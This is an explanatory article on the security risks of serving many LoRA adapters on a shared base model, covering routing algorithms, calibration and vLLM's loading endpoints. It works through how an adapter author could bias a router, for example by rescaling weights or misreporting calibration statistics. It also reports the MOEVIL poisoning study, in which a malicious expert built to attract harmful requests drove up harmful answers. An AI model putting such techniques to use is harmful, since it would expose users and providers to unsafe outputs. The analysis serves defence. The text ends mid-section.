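# Safety risks of dynamic adapter routing and multi-tenant adapter serving

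## How does one server run many adapters, and who chooses among them?

An adapter is a small set of trained weights that changes how a larger AI model, called the base model, behaves. The base model stays fixed, so one copy can serve many customers at once, each with their own adapter. One customer's adapter might be trained for writing database queries, and another's for answering support questions in a company's house style. Providers call each customer a tenant and the arrangement multi-tenant serving. In some systems, software called a router picks the adapter for each request, which is known as dynamic adapter routing.

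Sharing a base model saves a lot of hardware, but it also puts weights from many authors into the same running program as other people's requests. Most of the safety problems in this field come from this.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

A neural network consists mostly of large matrices of numbers, its weights, by which it multiplies whatever comes in. Retraining all of them for each customer would be expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the commonest kind of adapter, leaves the original matrix W0 alone and learns a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices B and A:

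W = W0 + BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the adapter's rank, and it is far smaller than d or k. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it needs 65,536 numbers in B and as many in A, for a total of 131,072, which is less than 1% of the original. But the correction can shift the matrix's output along at most 16 independent directions out of 4,096.

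A model has many such matrices, so a real adapter is bigger than the example. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) took a census of 7,051 LoRA adapters shared on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The adapters were for seven widely used language models. Their median rank was 16, and three quarters of them changed all seven main matrices in each layer. The median adapter file was 160 MiB for a base model with 8 billion weights, which fills about 16 GB of memory at the usual precision.

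### Many adapters in one batch

A server can merge an adapter into the base model by computing W0 + BA once and storing the result. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the base model, but each adapter needs its own copy of the model. Alternatively, the server can leave W0 unchanged and compute the correction separately, multiplying the input first by A and then by B. In the worked example, this adds 131,072 multiplications per token (a word or piece of a word) to the 16.8 million that the base matrix already needs.

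Keeping adapters separate also lets the server batch requests for different adapters together, which matters because GPUs are efficient only when they process many requests at once. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how the server stacks the waiting requests and multiplies them all by W0 in one operation, then computes each request's correction and adds it to that request's result. Requests from different tenants therefore go through the base computation together, but each adapter affects only the requests that specify it.

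Although the arithmetic for each request is separate, requests in the same batch can still delay one another. Language models produce text one token at a time, and after every step a modern server drops finished requests from the batch and lets new ones in. *CARASERVE* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new arrival interrupts all the other requests in the batch while the server loads its adapter and reads its prompt. In tests with 512 rank-64 adapters on Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, adapter loading took up 10% of the average request's total time at three requests per second and 20% at nine.

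A high-rank adapter can also slow other tenants' requests, because the GPU routines size their work to the largest adapter in the batch. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, ran a rank-8 and a rank-128 adapter on the same server. For the slowest 5% of requests to the rank-8 adapter, the wait for a first token was 84% longer than on a server that ran only rank-8 requests.

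As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (its "keys" and "values") in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token it generates. An adapter usually changes these results, so a cache built under one adapter is generally wrong for another, even when the text is identical. This affects how servers keep tenants' caches apart.

### Moving adapters between disk, CPU and GPU memory

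An adapter normally starts on disk or in remote storage, then moves into the server's main (CPU) memory and from there into GPU memory, where it is "resident" and ready for use. GPU space is scarce because adapters share it with the KV cache. Li and colleagues report that a rank-64 adapter for three of the matrices in each layer of Llama2-7B takes up about 100 MiB, as much as the cache for 200 tokens of text.

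CPU memory also runs short at a large enough scale. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that an adapter for a model with 200 billion weights takes about 2 GB, so five hundred would fill a terabyte on every server that kept the full set. Their system gives each server only the adapters it currently needs and copies others from a neighbouring server's memory over a fast network.

Operators therefore set limits. The *LoRA Serving* documentation for SGLang, a widely used open-source inference engine, gives a default limit of eight adapters per batch and a separate cap on the number held in CPU memory. vLLM, the engine research prototypes most often build on, evicts the least recently used adapter when it needs room.

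Li and colleagues found that loading an adapter from CPU to GPU memory takes between a few and a few tens of milliseconds, depending on the adapter's rank, for Llama2-7B on an NVIDIA A10, a mid-range data-centre GPU. *Predictive-LoRA* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 to 45 milliseconds for a rank-64 adapter on the same model. It also reports the median delay on faster A100 GPUs when a request arrives for an adapter that is not already loaded. The delay was 68 milliseconds with S-LoRA, an earlier research system, and 22 with the paper's own system, which predicts demand and loads adapters in advance. The adapters were synthetic and the request pattern came from a trace of ordinary cloud functions, so the gain from prediction may not carry over to real adapter traffic.

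Adapter loads in production can take far longer. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services*, analysed 27,415 adapter loads from a commercial image-generation service run by Alibaba. The mean load time was 4.40 seconds, the median was 4.38, and one load in a hundred took more than 8.21 seconds. These figures are roughly a hundred times those for Llama2-7B, and the loading path explains much of the difference. *Understanding Diffusion Model Serving in Production* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which first described this service, reports that its adapters are 100 MB to 1 GB in size and that the path begins in distributed storage.

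*SwiftDiffusion* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an intermediate time from a different Alibaba platform, where fetching two adapters totalling about 800 MiB from a remote cache took just over a second. Downloads from the public internet are slower still. The manual for KServe, an open-source tool that deploys models on clusters, gives an estimate of 10 to 60 seconds per adapter from Hugging Face (*LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService*).

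These numbers limit what a provider can check and when. A provider can run a safety test of several minutes between a customer's upload and the first request, but not during a 40-millisecond load while other tenants' requests wait.

### Three ways to choose

In most deployed software, the client names the adapter in its request. With vLLM, the operator can register each adapter under a name when the server starts, and the client puts that name in the request field that would otherwise hold the model's name. KServe works the same way and fixes the list of adapters at start-up. NVIDIA's serving framework, Dynamo, can add and remove adapters while the server runs, but the client must still supply an exact, case-sensitive name, according to its documentation, *LoRA Adapters*. The name only identifies the adapter, so the provider must separately determine whether the caller may use it.

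The customer's account can also determine which adapter is used. The provider's front end or the tenant's own application fills in the adapter's name based on who is asking, and the person typing the prompt may never learn that an adapter exists. The inference engine receives the same kind of request as in the first method, but the two methods differ in who can change the name.

The third way is to let a router choose the adapter from the content of the request. This is the least common method in serving systems, although researchers have written a great deal about it. Kliukovkin examined 62 systems for serving many variants of one model and found only three that choose the adapter themselves: EdgeLoRA, ME-Switch and MoLoRA. MoLoRA chooses again for every token, so a single answer can draw on several adapters. Almost all the other systems assume that the request includes the adapter's name.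 Most studies of routing measure the quality of the answers but not the overhead that selection would add on a busy server. The techniques that Kliukovkin found in production engines were mainly the older ones: shared batches, memory management, and sending a request to a machine that already holds its adapter.

Engineers also call that last technique routing, which causes some confusion. In Dynamo, and in the system that Jaiswal and colleagues built, the "router" picks a server for a request whose adapter has already been chosen. The component that matters for safety picks the adapter itself. How it scores the candidates, and whether an adapter's author can influence the scores, need separate discussion.

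### One adapter or several

A batch may contain dozens of adapters while each request uses only one. In composition, the server instead applies two or more adapters to the base model for the same request, usually by adding their weighted corrections.

W = W0 + s1·B1A1 + s2·B2A2

The numbers s1 and s2 set each adapter's strength. Neither adapter's author trained the resulting model, and perhaps nobody has tested it.

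Image services routinely do this by merging. Li and colleagues found that providers of these services typically process one request at a time, because a single image keeps a high-end GPU busy and they gain little from batching requests together. Their SwiftDiffusion system adds all of a request's adapters directly into the base weights, generates the image, and removes the adapters before the next request. Successive tenants of such a service therefore share one set of weights, which the server rewrites for each request.

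Two public datasets show how often people combine adapters for images, and the rates differ widely. The first, which Zhang and colleagues analysed, covers 24 days in late 2024. The second, from *KATZ* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 500,000 requests to two Alibaba image services for online retail over 20 days in May and June 2024.

| Service | No adapter | One | Two or more | Reported by |
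|---|---|---|---|---|
| General image generation | 77.7% | 20.7% | 1.6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Retail images, service A | 0.2% | 8.8% | 91% | Li and colleagues |
| Retail images, service B | 7.2% | 73.6% | 19.2% | Li and colleagues |

The first row is based on 68,195 processing records. In a second file from the same service, with different coverage, adapters appear in 16.8% of requests instead of 22.3%. Lin and colleagues reported that 78.8% of requests used none, so the figures for that one service roughly agree. But composition is rare in some products and normal in others, and a provider can't tell which applies to its own product without checking its logs.

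The general service also had few combinations in regular use. Among the 274 adapters that appeared at least ten times, Zhang and colleagues counted 68 recurring pairs out of more than 37,000 possible ones. In 85.8% of the requests with several adapters, every pair was a recurring one. If other services are similar, a provider could test most of the combinations its customers use, but would still miss the rare ones.

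None of this describes language services. Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model requests that says which adapter each one used. The best partial data come from Jaiswal and colleagues, who studied an unnamed company's traffic in October 2025. The company had more than a thousand adapters in production, and for one base model in one region, the top five received over 70% of requests. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest merging such popular adapters into copies of the base model on dedicated servers, which would leave the many small customers to share GPUs with one another. Each request in the trace they used for testing lists a single adapter, so the trace can't show how often adapters are composed. Software for composing language adapters on the fly exists, but nobody has published how much it is used.

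### Who controls what

Four parties influence any answer that such a server produces. The provider runs the hardware and the base model, decides which adapters may load, and limits their number and rank. It also controls access to the server's management functions. NVIDIA warns operators to keep Dynamo's loading interface on a trusted administrative network, because anyone who reaches it can make the server fetch and load model files.

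The tenant supplies adapters or picks them from a catalogue, and usually builds the application that names an adapter in each request. The end user controls the prompt. When the adapter is named or fixed, the prompt doesn't affect which weights run, but a router chooses the adapter based on the prompt.

The adapter author controls the weights and any description that comes with them. The author's work is done before a request arrives, and the author may have no relationship with the provider. Often a tenant trains its own adapters and is therefore also their author. In other cases the author is a stranger. KServe, for example, can download an adapter from a Hugging Face address. In Kliukovkin's census of adapters on that site, 1% received 30% of the downloads over a month. Downloads are a poor guide to live traffic, but this concentration suggests that one widely copied adapter could end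 up on many servers.

Research on serving has mostly treated all four parties as trustworthy. Only one of the 62 systems that Kliukovkin coded had any form of trust as a design goal, which was to keep a user's intermediate data private when a computation runs on two machines. None dealt with admitting adapters from untrusted authors.

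## How does a router choose adapters, and can an adapter's author bias the choice?

A router scores every adapter in the library for the current request or token, then applies the highest-scoring adapter or a weighted mix of the top few. The scores may come from a small network that the provider trains, a written description of each adapter, or the adapter's own weights. Adapter authors produce the weights and often the description, so they have some influence over how often their adapters run. An author might want more traffic because a marketplace pays by use, or because the adapter contains harmful behaviour that takes effect only when the router picks the adapter.

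### Trained gates and written descriptions

The commonest trained router is a gate, an idea borrowed from mixture-of-experts models, in which a built-in router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, give the standard form:

p = softmax(Wh)

Here h is the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer, and W is a matrix with one row per adapter. Multiplying them gives one number per adapter, and the softmax function turns these into positive weights that add up to 1. The provider trains W on example tasks so that the gate gives more weight to adapters that reduce the model's errors.

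The drawback of trained routers is upkeep. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) lists ten systems whose trained routers need retraining or updating whenever someone adds an adapter. It also describes an exception, PHAT-GOOSE, which trains a small gate for each adapter separately. A new adapter therefore comes with its own gating vector, and whoever trained that vector influences the adapter's routing score.

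Choosing adapters by their descriptions avoids the retraining. *JevSoup* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a ready-made model called Jev, which takes the request and a card describing each adapter and returns a probability for every adapter. The server then combines the two most probable adapters. With 14 adapters on a 4-billion-parameter model, the pairs Jev chose averaged 74.6% accuracy across tasks, compared with 72.4% for random pairs combined the same way.

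The researchers wrote those cards themselves from the task definitions. On an open platform, adapter authors would probably write their own and could exaggerate. People who study routing among AI agents already treat this as a threat. *Linguistic Firewall* (2026) tests routers against a malicious agent whose description is written to attract queries.

### Arrow: one direction per adapter

Public adapters often come without their training data, and a provider may not want to retrain a gate every week. Several research groups have therefore built routers that need no training and work mainly from the adapters' weights. One is Arrow, from Ostapenko and colleagues.

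Arrow begins with a standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, which rewrites an adapter's correction as a product of three matrices:

BA = U S Vᵀ

For a rank-r adapter, the columns of V are r perpendicular directions in the input space, each of length 1. S holds a singular value for each direction, which measures how strongly the adapter amplifies an input pointing that way. The columns of U are the matching output directions, also perpendicular and of length 1.

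Arrow keeps only the input direction with the largest singular value, v, and uses it to represent the whole adapter. For an input x, the score is

score = |v · x|

The score uses an absolute value because v and −v are equally valid answers to the decomposition. The router picks the k adapters with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights with a softmax. It does this for every token at every layer, so one answer can involve thousands of separate choices.

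When Arrow mixes two adapters, it averages their A matrices and their B matrices separately and then multiplies the averages. The product therefore includes B1A2 and B2A1, which pair one author's matrix with the other's. These cross terms don't appear when a server adds the two weighted corrections, and neither author has trained them.

Arrow is based on the idea that an adapter responds most strongly to inputs like those it was trained on. But its score doesn't always pick the adapter with the strongest response, as Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) prove in *SEQR* with a small counterexample. One adapter amplifies horizontal inputs by 2 and vertical ones by 1. The other amplifies inputs along one diagonal by 3 and along the opposite diagonal by 1. For a horizontal input of length 1, the Arrow scores are 1 and 0.71, so the router chooses the first adapter. But the corrections they would add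 have lengths 2 and 2.24, so the second responds more strongly.

In a test with ten adapters, Fleshman and Van Durme found that Arrow picked the adapter that responded most strongly for only 16% of tokens, compared with the 10% expected from random choice.

### SpectR and LAG: more of each adapter

An earlier paper by the same two researchers, Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *SpectR*, tries to fix Arrow's reliance on a single direction. SpectR uses all r of them:

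score = length of Vᵀx

SpectR scores each adapter by the length of the part of the input that lies within the adapter's r directions. A test used nine task adapters on each of four base models and counted a token as correctly routed if the right adapter was among the top four. Random choice would succeed 44% of the time. Arrow averaged between 48% and 50%, depending on the model, and SpectR between 52% and 55%. On one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, SpectR fell below chance on all four models.

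Answer quality hardly suffered. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SpectR reached 81.8% of the accuracy of the adapters trained for each task, compared with 80.6% for Arrow and 80.7% for averaging all nine adapters for every input. Fleshman and Van Durme suggest that many of the "wrong" choices were adapters for similar tasks. A provider's ordinary quality tests could therefore easily miss a router that sends traffic to unexpected adapters.

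Their later papers describe SpectR differently. They include the singular values:

score = length of S Vᵀx

Because the columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying by U doesn't change a vector's length. The new score is therefore the length of BAx, the correction that the adapter would add to the layer's output. Researchers call this length the activation norm. The router now picks whichever adapter would change the output most. Unlike the first version of SpectR, which depends only on the directions of an adapter's weights, the restated version also depends on their size, which an author can easily change.

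Scoring every direction of every adapter is slow for a big library. *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) introduces LAG, which chooses an adapter in two stages. Arrow first narrows the library to 20 adapters, and the restated SpectR score then picks one of them. LAG again makes this choice for each token and layer.

The test library had 1,000 adapters, each trained on one Wikipedia article, plus a few for tasks such as fact checking. LAG achieved 92.1% of the performance of a model that was always given the right adapters, compared with 84.8% for Arrow alone. A shortlist of five adapters was enough for most of the gain. But LAG isn't guaranteed to choose the adapter that produces the largest correction, because that adapter may not be on the shortlist.

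### SEQR and the cost of routing

SEQR finds the adapter with the largest correction much more efficiently, but it requires every adapter in the library to share the same A matrix. The provider fills A with random numbers and freezes it, and each author trains only B. Fleshman and Van Durme found that adapters trained this way were about as accurate as ordinary ones, differing by at most 2% on any of ten tasks.

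Before serving, the provider splits each B into a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1, and a small r-by-r matrix R. For each input, the server computes z = Ax once for the whole library. The score for each adapter is then

score = length of Rz

Multiplying by Q wouldn't change this length, so the score equals the length of BAx. The saving comes from R being small. For a rank-8 adapter, R has 64 entries, whereas A alone has 32,768 in a layer with 4,096 inputs.

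The SEQR paper compares the routing cost per token for 1,000 rank-8 adapters on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix:

| Method | Score | Always finds the largest correction? | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | length of BAx | Yes | 66 million |
| SpectR, restated | length of S Vᵀx | Yes | 33 million |
| LAG | Arrow shortlist of 20, then length of S Vᵀx | No | 5 million |
| Arrow | size of v · x | No | 4 million |
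| SEQR | length of Rz | Yes, before calibration | 64,000 |

SEQR needs about one sixty-fourth of Arrow's operations. That count excludes the shared multiplication by A, which adds about 33,000 operations, but the server needs that result anyway to apply the chosen adapter. The advantage shrinks as rank grows, and above rank 64 Arrow would need fewer operations for a matrix of this size. The server also has to repeat the work throughout the model. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) notes that Arrow's computation grows with the number of adapters multiplied by the number of layers.

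Better routing improved answers modestly. Across the ten tasks, SEQR averaged 93.5% of the accuracy of the correct adapters, LAG 92.9% and Arrow 90.9%. The difference between SEQR and LAG could be chance (p = 0.096). Averaging all the adapters did much worse here, at 67.5%.

SEQR requires adapters to share a frozen A matrix, which limits where a provider can use it. Most adapters on public sites don't meet this requirement because their authors trained the A matrix. SEQR suits an organisation that controls how its adapters are trained, or a provider that gives customers the frozen matrix and takes back only B.

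### One adapter with the largest scores on every dataset

Scoring adapters by the size of their corrections assumes that those sizes are comparable. Fleshman and Van Durme found that they roughly were for ordinary adapters, each with its own A, but not for adapters with a shared A. In the shared case, the adapter trained on DBpedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries, had the largest average score on all ten datasets, including the nine it wasn't trained on. Nobody had tampered with this adapter, but its corrections were larger, so a router using the raw scores would have sent it a great deal of traffic that belonged to other adapters.

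The remedy is calibration. For each adapter, the provider runs examples from that adapter's own training data and records the mean score, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the scores vary. During serving, the router uses

calibrated score = (raw score − μ) / σ

An input typical of the adapter's training data now scores around zero, no matter how large the adapter's weights are. An input that produces a weaker response than usual scores below zero. After this change, the average scores again distinguished the datasets about as well as they did for ordinary adapters.

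Calibration also changes what the router guarantees. The SEQR paper proves that ranking by raw score finds the adapter with the largest correction, but its published algorithm ranks calibrated scores, which can select a different adapter. Suppose one adapter scores 3 when its usual score is 4, and another scores 2, its usual score. If both have the same deviation, calibration ranks the second higher, although its correction is smaller. The second is probably the better choice, but the paper's "strict routing guarantees" apply to the raw scores and concern only the size of a correction, which can be largest for a harmful adapter.

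### LoRAWeaver: direction instead of size

LoRAWeaver chooses adapters without considering the size of their effect on a request. D Souza and colleagues argue that the direction of this effect indicates an adapter's relevance better than the size does.

The provider first runs 20 examples from each adapter's training data through the base model and averages the hidden states at each layer. It applies the adapter to that average and stores the direction of the result as the adapter's prototype. When a request arrives, the server averages the hidden states of its tokens, applies every adapter to the average, and compares each result with the corresponding prototype:

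score = cosine of the angle between BAh and the prototype

Here h is the request's average hidden state. The score is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The server takes the top three adapters at each layer and mixes them with weights based on the same scores. These choices stay fixed for the whole request, unlike those of Arrow and SpectR, which can change with every token.

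LoRAWeaver provides no guarantee comparable to SEQR's, so the evidence for it is experimental. D Souza and colleagues tested it with 48 public adapters for Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On the smaller model, LoRAWeaver averaged 50.2 points over a mixed set of tasks. When they changed only the signal, from the cosine to the size of the response, the average fell by 13.3 points. That drop overstates the weakness of size as a signal, because SpectR, which also uses size but chooses for each token, scored 48.2 in the same comparison. LoRAWeaver led SpectR by more on the larger model, 56.9 to 46.7.

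It is also slow to choose. Running a request through all 48 adapters took about 0.29 seconds on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU, and the time grows in proportion to the number of adapters. This delay occurs once per request, so it matters less for long answers.

Different layers often use different adapters. On one set of science questions, LoRAWeaver scored 70, against 66 for the adapter trained for that task, and D Souza and colleagues think the variety across layers may be the reason. This variety also makes audits harder. The 7-billion-weight model has 64 matrices with adapters attached, so a single request involves 64 separate choices of three adapters, and a log that names one adapter per request would not show which adapters ran.

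### What happens if an author doubles B?

The following example is deduced from the published algorithms and is not a reported attack. Suppose a library has two adapters, and for a certain input their corrections have lengths 3 and 2. A router that compares raw lengths picks the first. If the second adapter's author doubles every number in its B matrix, the correction BAx doubles too. Its length rises to 4, so the router picks the second adapter, even though that adapter has learned nothing new about the input.

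The same thing can happen by accident. LoRA training software multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor that the adapter's author sets, and the SpectR paper folds this factor into B. Two equally good adapters trained with different scaling factors may therefore get very different amounts of traffic.

Calibration cancels the doubling if somebody measures the mean and deviation again afterwards, because both of them double too. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic:

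| | First adapter | Second adapter | Second adapter, B doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Honest mean and deviation | 3 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 5 and 1 |
| Calibrated score | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Calibrated score with the old mean and deviation | 0 | −1 | 3 |

When the figures are accurate, the first adapter scores highest in every case. If the provider keeps the old figures after the author uploads a new version, the doubled adapter scores highest by a wide margin. An author who supplies the figures could also understate the mean, which raises the adapter's score on every input.

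With calibration, the provider has to trust whoever supplies the mean and deviation, rather than the weights. The provider could measure both itself, but the SEQR method uses each adapter's own training data, which a tenant may be unwilling to share. If the adapter's author sends a sample instead, the author chooses what goes into it. The provider could avoid this by using one common set of inputs for all adapters. The SEQR experiments didn't try this, so its effect on routing accuracy is unknown.

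The other routers respond to doubling in different ways:

- **Arrow** scores stay the same, because the vector v has length 1 whatever the size of the weights. The first published version of SpectR is unaffected for the same reason.
- **LAG** compares sizes in its second stage, so a doubled adapter gains an advantage once it is on the shortlist. Whether doubling also helps it get there is unclear. The LAG paper describes the Arrow vector as having length 1 in one place, and in another takes it from a matrix already multiplied by the singular values.
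- **LoRAWeaver** selects the same adapters as before, because a cosine ignores length. But D Souza and colleagues note that the scaling factor still applies when the server mixes the selected adapters. If the author doubled B, that adapter's correction would have twice its former size in the mix, at the same nominal weight.
- **Trained gates** compute their scores from the hidden state and not from the adapter's weights. Doubling B in one layer doesn't change the gate's score there, although it can alter the hidden states that reach later layers.

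Doubling may also make the adapter's answers worse, because the adapter now changes the model twice as much as it was trained to. A provider that compares the size of a new adapter's corrections with those of the rest of the library would quickly catch a crude version.

Even when the score ignores size, an adapter's author can influence the choice in other ways. The author's training determines which way Arrow's vector points, and LoRAWeaver's prototype depends on 20 examples that somebody has to supply. Rank also matters, though this is again a deduction from the formulas. Under the first version of SpectR, high-rank adapters have an advantage because an adapter with more directions captures more of a typical input. Under LoRAWeaver, low rank is an advantage. A rank-1 adapter can push only along a single line, so its cosine is always 1 or −1, and it gets a perfect score for any input on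 the right side. The SpectR accuracy comparison used only rank-8 adapters, and the 48 adapters in the main LoRAWeaver tests all had rank 6, so neither would have revealed an effect of rank. A provider could avoid this bias by requiring all adapters in the library to have the same rank.

### Has anyone tested an adapter built to attract traffic?

Apparently, no one has published a test of this on a router for LoRA adapters. The papers on Arrow, SpectR, LAG, SEQR and LoRAWeaver use libraries of honestly trained adapters and measure accuracy and efficiency. It is unknown how much an author could gain in practice, or how much less useful the adapter would become.

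The closest evidence comes from a system in which a trained gate chooses among components larger than adapters. *MOEVIL* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2025) studied a provider that combines four fine-tuned models from different sources into a mixture-of-experts model. The four models specialise in mathematics, coding, commonsense reasoning and biomedicine. The provider takes a large block of weights from each layer of each model and trains a gate to choose among them. In the experiment, an attacker supplied the mathematics expert, having built it to give harmful answers and to make the gate choose it for harmful requests. The attacker had no access to the gate or its training.

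Kim and colleagues then sent the combined model 520 harmful requests and used a separate safety model to judge the answers. A combination based on Llama gave harmful answers to 0.58% of the requests with four benign experts, and to 79.42% with the attacker's expert included. For a combination based on Qwen, another family of models, the rate rose from 2.50% to 64.04%. Performance on ordinary tasks barely changed in the Llama version and fell slightly in the Qwen version, so a provider that tested only for usefulness would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

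The gate's behaviour did change, giving the attacker's expert more than a third of the total weight at the start of harmful answers in 11 of the 28 layers. The attacker's expert was certain to run in those layers, because the gate used the two experts with the highest weights and at most one other expert could have had a higher weight.

Attraction explains only part of the harm. Kim and colleagues also tested two simpler harmful experts that were not designed to influence the gate. Each gave harmful answers more than 96% of the time when used alone. In the Llama combination, one led to harmful answers for just 0.77% of requests and the other for 51.92%. A router can therefore dilute a harmful expert's effect a lot or only a little, and the provider can't tell which without testing the combination.

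The results also varied with the gate's design. The harmful share for the Llama version was 79.42% with the usual design. It fell to 32.88% when the gate chose a single expert at random according to its weights, and to 54.62% when the usual design had two more safe experts. Further safety training of the gate alone largely removed the harm from one bad expert but did little when there were two or more.

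It is hard to say how far these results apply to adapters. A LoRA adapter is much smaller than the blocks of weights in these experiments, and the training-free routers have no gate for an attacker to manipulate. But several of them compute their scores directly from the weights an author supplies, so the author has more direct influence than Kim and colleagues' attacker had. Few servers are exposed for now, since Kliukovkin found only three serving systems that choose adapters themselves. A provider that wants to add such a router could fairly easily test whether an author can bias it, by adding a rescaled adapter to a copy of its library and counting how many requests the router sends to it.

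## Can users steer which adapters run?

Users can influence which adapter runs through their requests, though they don't control its weights. On many servers a request can name an adapter, and under some settings a request can make the server load a new one. If a router chooses the adapter, the wording of the prompt affects the router's scores. Software manuals and security notices cover naming and loading in some detail, but the evidence on wording comes mainly from routers that choose between whole models rather than adapters.

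### Requests that name an adapter

vLLM takes the adapter's name in the model field, while SGLang has two interfaces. In the one modelled on OpenAI's, the client writes the model's name, a colon and then the adapter's name. In SGLang's own interface, the adapter has a separate field.

A client can often look up the adapter names. vLLM's `/v1/models` endpoint lists the base model and every loaded adapter. According to vLLM's adapter guide, each adapter's entry also gives the location of its files, such as a Hugging Face repository. A client that can read this list can therefore request adapters it was never offered, unless something in front of the engine checks its permissions.

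The type of data in a request can also determine the adapter. For example, some speech or image models come with an adapter that they need whenever the input includes audio, and the operator can make vLLM apply it automatically. But vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt, so if a request contains two kinds of data that each have a default adapter, neither runs. A user could therefore switch both off by attaching a picture and a sound clip. Usually this would just make the answer worse, but it would matter more if the operator relied on one of those adapters for safe behaviour.

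### Requests that load an adapter

Normally a client can use only the adapters that someone has already registered with the server. vLLM's optional resolver plugins remove this limit by searching for an adapter when a request first names it. vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins* describes the steps for adapters in a local folder:

1. A request names an adapter that the server hasn't loaded.
2. The plugin looks for a subfolder with that name inside a folder the operator has chosen.
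3. If the subfolder exists, the plugin reads the adapter's configuration file and checks that it is valid and matches the base model.
4. The server loads the adapter, answers the request and keeps the adapter available for later requests.

Step 3 checks compatibility. The file lists the adapter's type, its rank, the base model it was trained for and the matrices it changes. These fields don't show who trained the adapter or how it behaves, and the author normally supplies the file along with the weights.

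A second plugin downloads adapters from Hugging Face. The operator lists the allowed repositories, and a client's request names one of them and a folder inside it. The server downloads that folder if it contains an adapter configuration file. The list limits what users can load, but it covers whole repositories, so a repository's owner could apparently add a new adapter later and users could load it without the operator's further approval. The adapter guide describes remote downloads as insecure and not intended for production.

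Operators can also write their own resolvers, for instance to fetch adapters from cloud storage. The function they supply receives only the names of the base model and the requested adapter, so it can't distinguish between tenants by the caller's identity. If there are several resolvers, vLLM tries them in order and uses the first adapter it finds. Two adapters with the same name in different places could therefore be confused, since the order of the resolvers would decide which one ran.

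### The load and unload endpoints

Administrators can load and unload adapters without restarting the server. Each action has its own endpoint, an address that accepts a particular command. The loading endpoint takes the adapter's name and the location of its files.

The load command has an option to replace an adapter's weights while keeping its name. This is useful in reinforcement learning, where a training program keeps producing new versions of an adapter that is already answering requests. The same option would let an intruder swap the weights behind a name that other clients use. Those clients could not detect the change from the name, and their requests would still succeed.

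Honest mistakes can also go unnoticed. Adapters for mixture-of-experts models come in two file layouts, and vLLM has a mode that accepts both. In this mode, the server uses whichever layout the caller specifies, without inspecting the file. If the caller specifies the wrong one, the adapter loads without an error, but its weights end up in the wrong places and it produces meaningless output.

vLLM's *Security* page calls runtime loading "not a secure operation" and tells operators not to enable it on servers that untrusted clients can reach. The feature is off by default. To turn it on, the operator has to both enable adapter support and set `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING`. The page advises anyone who needs the feature to restrict both endpoints to trusted administrators, using network rules or a reverse proxy (a server in front of the engine that filters requests). An older version of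 vLLM's adapter guide explained the risk, warning that "users may participate in model adapter management".

The resolver plugins depend on the same variable, so an operator who sets it to let requests load adapters from a trusted folder also opens the load and unload endpoints, perhaps without meaning to.

Some management software requires runtime adapter loading. AIBrix, an open-source system for running vLLM on clusters, loads adapters onto servers from Hugging Face, cloud storage or a shared disk. AIBrix's *Lora Dynamic Loading* lists the variable that enables runtime loading as a requirement and describes the latest vLLM image as ready for production. According to vLLM's guide, runtime loading shouldn't be used in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. The two statements are compatible if only AIBrix's controller can reach the load endpoints, which the operator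 has to ensure. In the basic sample configuration, the engine accepts connections on every network interface and has no API key.

Like vLLM, NVIDIA's Dynamo can load adapters at runtime from the same kinds of sources. A fixed list of adapters, like KServe's, gives users fewer ways to interfere.

### What vLLM's API key protects

An operator can require clients to send an API key, a secret string that identifies authorised callers. In vLLM the key covers only addresses that begin with `/v1` and a few similar prefixes. The security page lists dozens of addresses, and these are the most relevant to adapters:

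| Address | What it does | Key required? |
|---|---|---|
| `/v1/chat/completions` | Answers a prompt | Yes |
| `/v1/models` | Lists the base model and adapters | Yes |
| `/v1/load_lora_adapter` | Loads an adapter, if runtime loading is on | Yes |
| `/v1/unload_lora_adapter` | Unloads an adapter, if runtime loading is on | Yes |
| `/invocations` | Runs the same inference functions as the `/v1` addresses | No |
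| `/update_weights` | Changes the model's weights | No |

The key protects the load and unload endpoints from strangers, but it doesn't separate users from administrators. A tenant who holds it for chat requests could also load, replace or remove adapters if runtime loading is on. SGLang is stricter because its load and unload endpoints require a separate administrator's key.

The `/invocations` address, which Amazon's SageMaker platform uses to send requests, is a bigger gap because it needs no key. If it handles adapter names as the `/v1` addresses do, anyone who can reach it can request any loaded adapter or make a resolver plugin load a new one. The security page calls the address "particularly concerning" and warns operators not to rely on the key alone, though it doesn't spell out this consequence for adapters. It recommends a reverse proxy that lets through only the addresses that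 end users need.

### Did CVE-2026-48746 expose the adapter endpoints?

From vLLM version 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, callers could also use the API without the key the operator had configured, according to MITRE's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-48746* (2026). Version 0.22.0 fixed this.

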